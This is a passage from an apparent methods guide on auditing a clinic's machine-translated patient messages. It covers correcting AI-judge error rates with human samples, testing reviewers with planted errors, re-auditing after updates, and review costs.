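Suppose the judge marks 4 percent of 19,500 messages as faulty. In a random sample of 500 other messages, it marks 18 (3.6 percent), while people mark 30 (6 percent). The judge's rate is 2.4 points too low in the sample, so the corrected estimate is 4 + 2.4, or 6.4 percent.

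The 95 percent confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus

1.96 × √(variance of (f − Y)/n + variance of f/N)

If the judge missed 16 of the 30 faulty messages and raised four false alarms, the margin of error with the judge included is 1.8 points. The human sample alone would give 6 percent, plus or minus 2.1 points. Adding the judge makes the estimate about as precise as if people had read 700 messages instead of 500.

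Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, set out three assumptions behind the method:

- The messages that people read come from the same population as the rest, as in a random sample. If they read only low-scoring messages, the correction will measure the judge's bias on those messages and may be wrong for the others.
- The judge did not learn from the sample used to correct it. If it did, its errors there will look too small and the interval will be too narrow.
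- The information that the judge needs is available for every message.

The estimate is unbiased even if the judge is poor, though a poor judge adds little precision. But an unbiased estimate is only right on average over many possible samples. A sample of 500 will contain the faulty dosing phrase two or three times on average, but about one sample in twelve will not contain it at all, and then the correction cannot account for it.

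### How much reading the correction saves

The saving depends on r, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human ones. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that for right-or-wrong verdicts, no unbiased method of this kind can multiply the effective sample size by more than

1 / (1 − r²)

| Correlation r | Gain in effective sample size | 600 human readings are worth at most |
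|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.04 | 625 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 800 |
| 0.8 | 2.78 | 1,667 |

For some African languages, the trained scorers reached correlations of around 0.5. These are rank correlations, so they are only a rough guide to r, but they suggest that the scorers could reduce the human reading by about a quarter.

Dorner and colleagues also showed that the gain can exceed 2 only if the judge agrees with people more often than the system it is judging is right. This condition is hard to meet when errors are rare. If 94 percent of the clinic's translations are sound, a judge that approves everything agrees with people 94 percent of the time and contributes nothing. In their experiments on English benchmarks, the gain exceeded 2 only when leading models judged a much weaker one.

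Rare errors reduce the saving further. At an error rate of 0.5 percent, a checker that catches 80 percent of faulty messages and approves 95 percent of sound ones would flag 80 faulty messages a month and 995 sound ones. The formulas in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) give an r of about 0.23 and a gain of 1.06, so 598 readings would give about as much precision as 633 without the checker. The checker would add little to an estimate of how many messages are faulty, but it would be an excellent guide to which ones to read, since a reviewer who read all 1,075 flagged messages would find four-fifths of the faulty ones.

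Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, applied the method to translation. They used six datasets from the WMT contests of 2022 to 2024, in which people had rated the output of 11 to 17 systems. To imitate a small budget, they repeatedly drew 20 to 200 passages with human ratings and 800 with only automatic scores, then estimated how much better one system was than another.

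Nominal 95 percent intervals based only on a prompted language model's scores contained the true difference only about 30 percent of the time. Intervals corrected with human ratings contained it close to 95 percent of the time and were consistently narrower than intervals based on human ratings alone. This is strong evidence for correcting automatic scores instead of using them uncorrected.

The savings were probably small for a typical scorer. Averaged over all the scorers, including old and weak ones, the correlation with human ratings was 0.27 to 0.43 for a single system's output, depending on the dataset, and only 0.17 to 0.25 for the difference between two systems. Squaring these averages suggests that a clinic would save roughly 7 to 18 percent when measuring one system and 3 to 6 percent when choosing between two, though it would save more with the best scorers. *Toward More Effective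 Human Evaluation for Machine Translation* (2022), which combined stratified sampling with a related correction, also found reliable savings hard to achieve because the samples varied so much.

None of the six datasets involved a low-resource language. A clinic working in such a language would have to measure r itself, because published figures are scarce. Of the 33 papers on AI judges that Doğruöz and colleagues surveyed, only eight drew at least half of their languages from the low-resource group.

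### Planting errors to test reviewers

The figure of 748 messages is based on the assumption that reviewers miss one error in five. To measure how many they actually miss, the clinic can slip known errors into the review queue, without sending them to patients, and count how many the reviewers report. If they catch 40 out of 50, their detection rate is 80 percent, give or take about 11 percentage points. Planted errors may also keep reviewers attentive when only one real message in 200 is faulty.

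*QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) used planted errors to test professional translators who were correcting machine translations from English into Italian and Dutch. The 13 critical errors included negated statements and changed numbers. In the main experiment, some of the 24 translators saw suspect words highlighted and others did not. Those with highlights corrected 16 to 20 percent more of the planted errors, yet most said the highlights had not helped them find anything they would otherwise have missed, which suggests that reviewers' opinions are a poor substitute for a test.

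Making plausible errors requires someone who knows the language. For the XQ-MEval dataset, Liu and colleagues had AI insert errors into good translations and asked native speakers to confirm that each one was a real error. The clinic could do the same, but reviewers who catch every planted error may still miss a kind that nobody thought to plant.

Planted errors are also a misleading test of a model's own uncertainty. In the experiment by Sarti and colleagues, only the highlights based on the translation model's uncertainty marked all 13 errors in both languages. But people had planted those errors, so the model probably gave the wrong words a low probability. It may give a high probability to its own habitual mistakes, such as the clinic's dosing phrase.

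### Repeating the audit after an update

If the software stays the same, the clinic can combine its samples, and six clean monthly samples of 100 show about as much as one clean sample of 600. After an update, the clinic has to start counting again, because the new version may translate "every other day" correctly but get "every eight hours" wrong. A clean sample of 100 in the first month after the update shows only that the error rate is below about 3 percent.

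Updating either the translation system or the AI judge also makes the correction out of date. Dorner and colleagues point out that a judge's bias can vary widely between the models it judges, so people have to measure it again for each one. Mehrabi and colleagues advise checking the choice of judge and prompt in each language before relying on them.

A company may update its online translation service without telling the clinic. To catch this, the clinic can translate the same 200 English sentences every week and have a program compare the results with last week's. A change in wording suggests an update, and nobody has to read the language to notice it. The 200 sentences should include every phrase that the service has mistranslated before, so that the clinic can see whether an old error has returned. Finding new errors still requires a person who reads the language to check a fresh sample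 of translations.

### What the reading costs

*Learning from Many Voices* (2024), a study of literary translation, hired 48 translators through two freelance websites at $40 for about an hour of work. For each of the 30 items in a task, a translator compared two English versions of a French passage and briefly explained their choice. If a task took about an hour, each item cost $1.33. The raters of African-language translations earned about 18 cents per rating. The table applies both rates to the clinic.

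| What the reviewer reads each month | Messages | Hours at 30 an hour | Cost at $40 an hour | Cost at 18 cents each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random dosing messages | 59 | 2 | $79 | $11 |
| Random messages | 598 | 20 | $797 | $108 |
| Random messages, allowing for missed errors | 748 | 25 | $997 | $135 |
| Every message | 20,000 | 667 | $26,667 | $3,600 |

Thirty messages an hour is probably slow for short texts. The fastest Dutch translators in the experiment by Sarti and colleagues read and corrected text at more than 300 characters a minute. At that speed, 598 messages of 200 characters each would take under seven hours.

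The table leaves out the cost of finding and training reviewers, which may be the largest expense for a language with few qualified ones. It is also based on one reviewer per message. Reviewers often disagree, so the clinic should have a second person read any message that the first marks as faulty. This would add little to the cost because so few messages are faulty.
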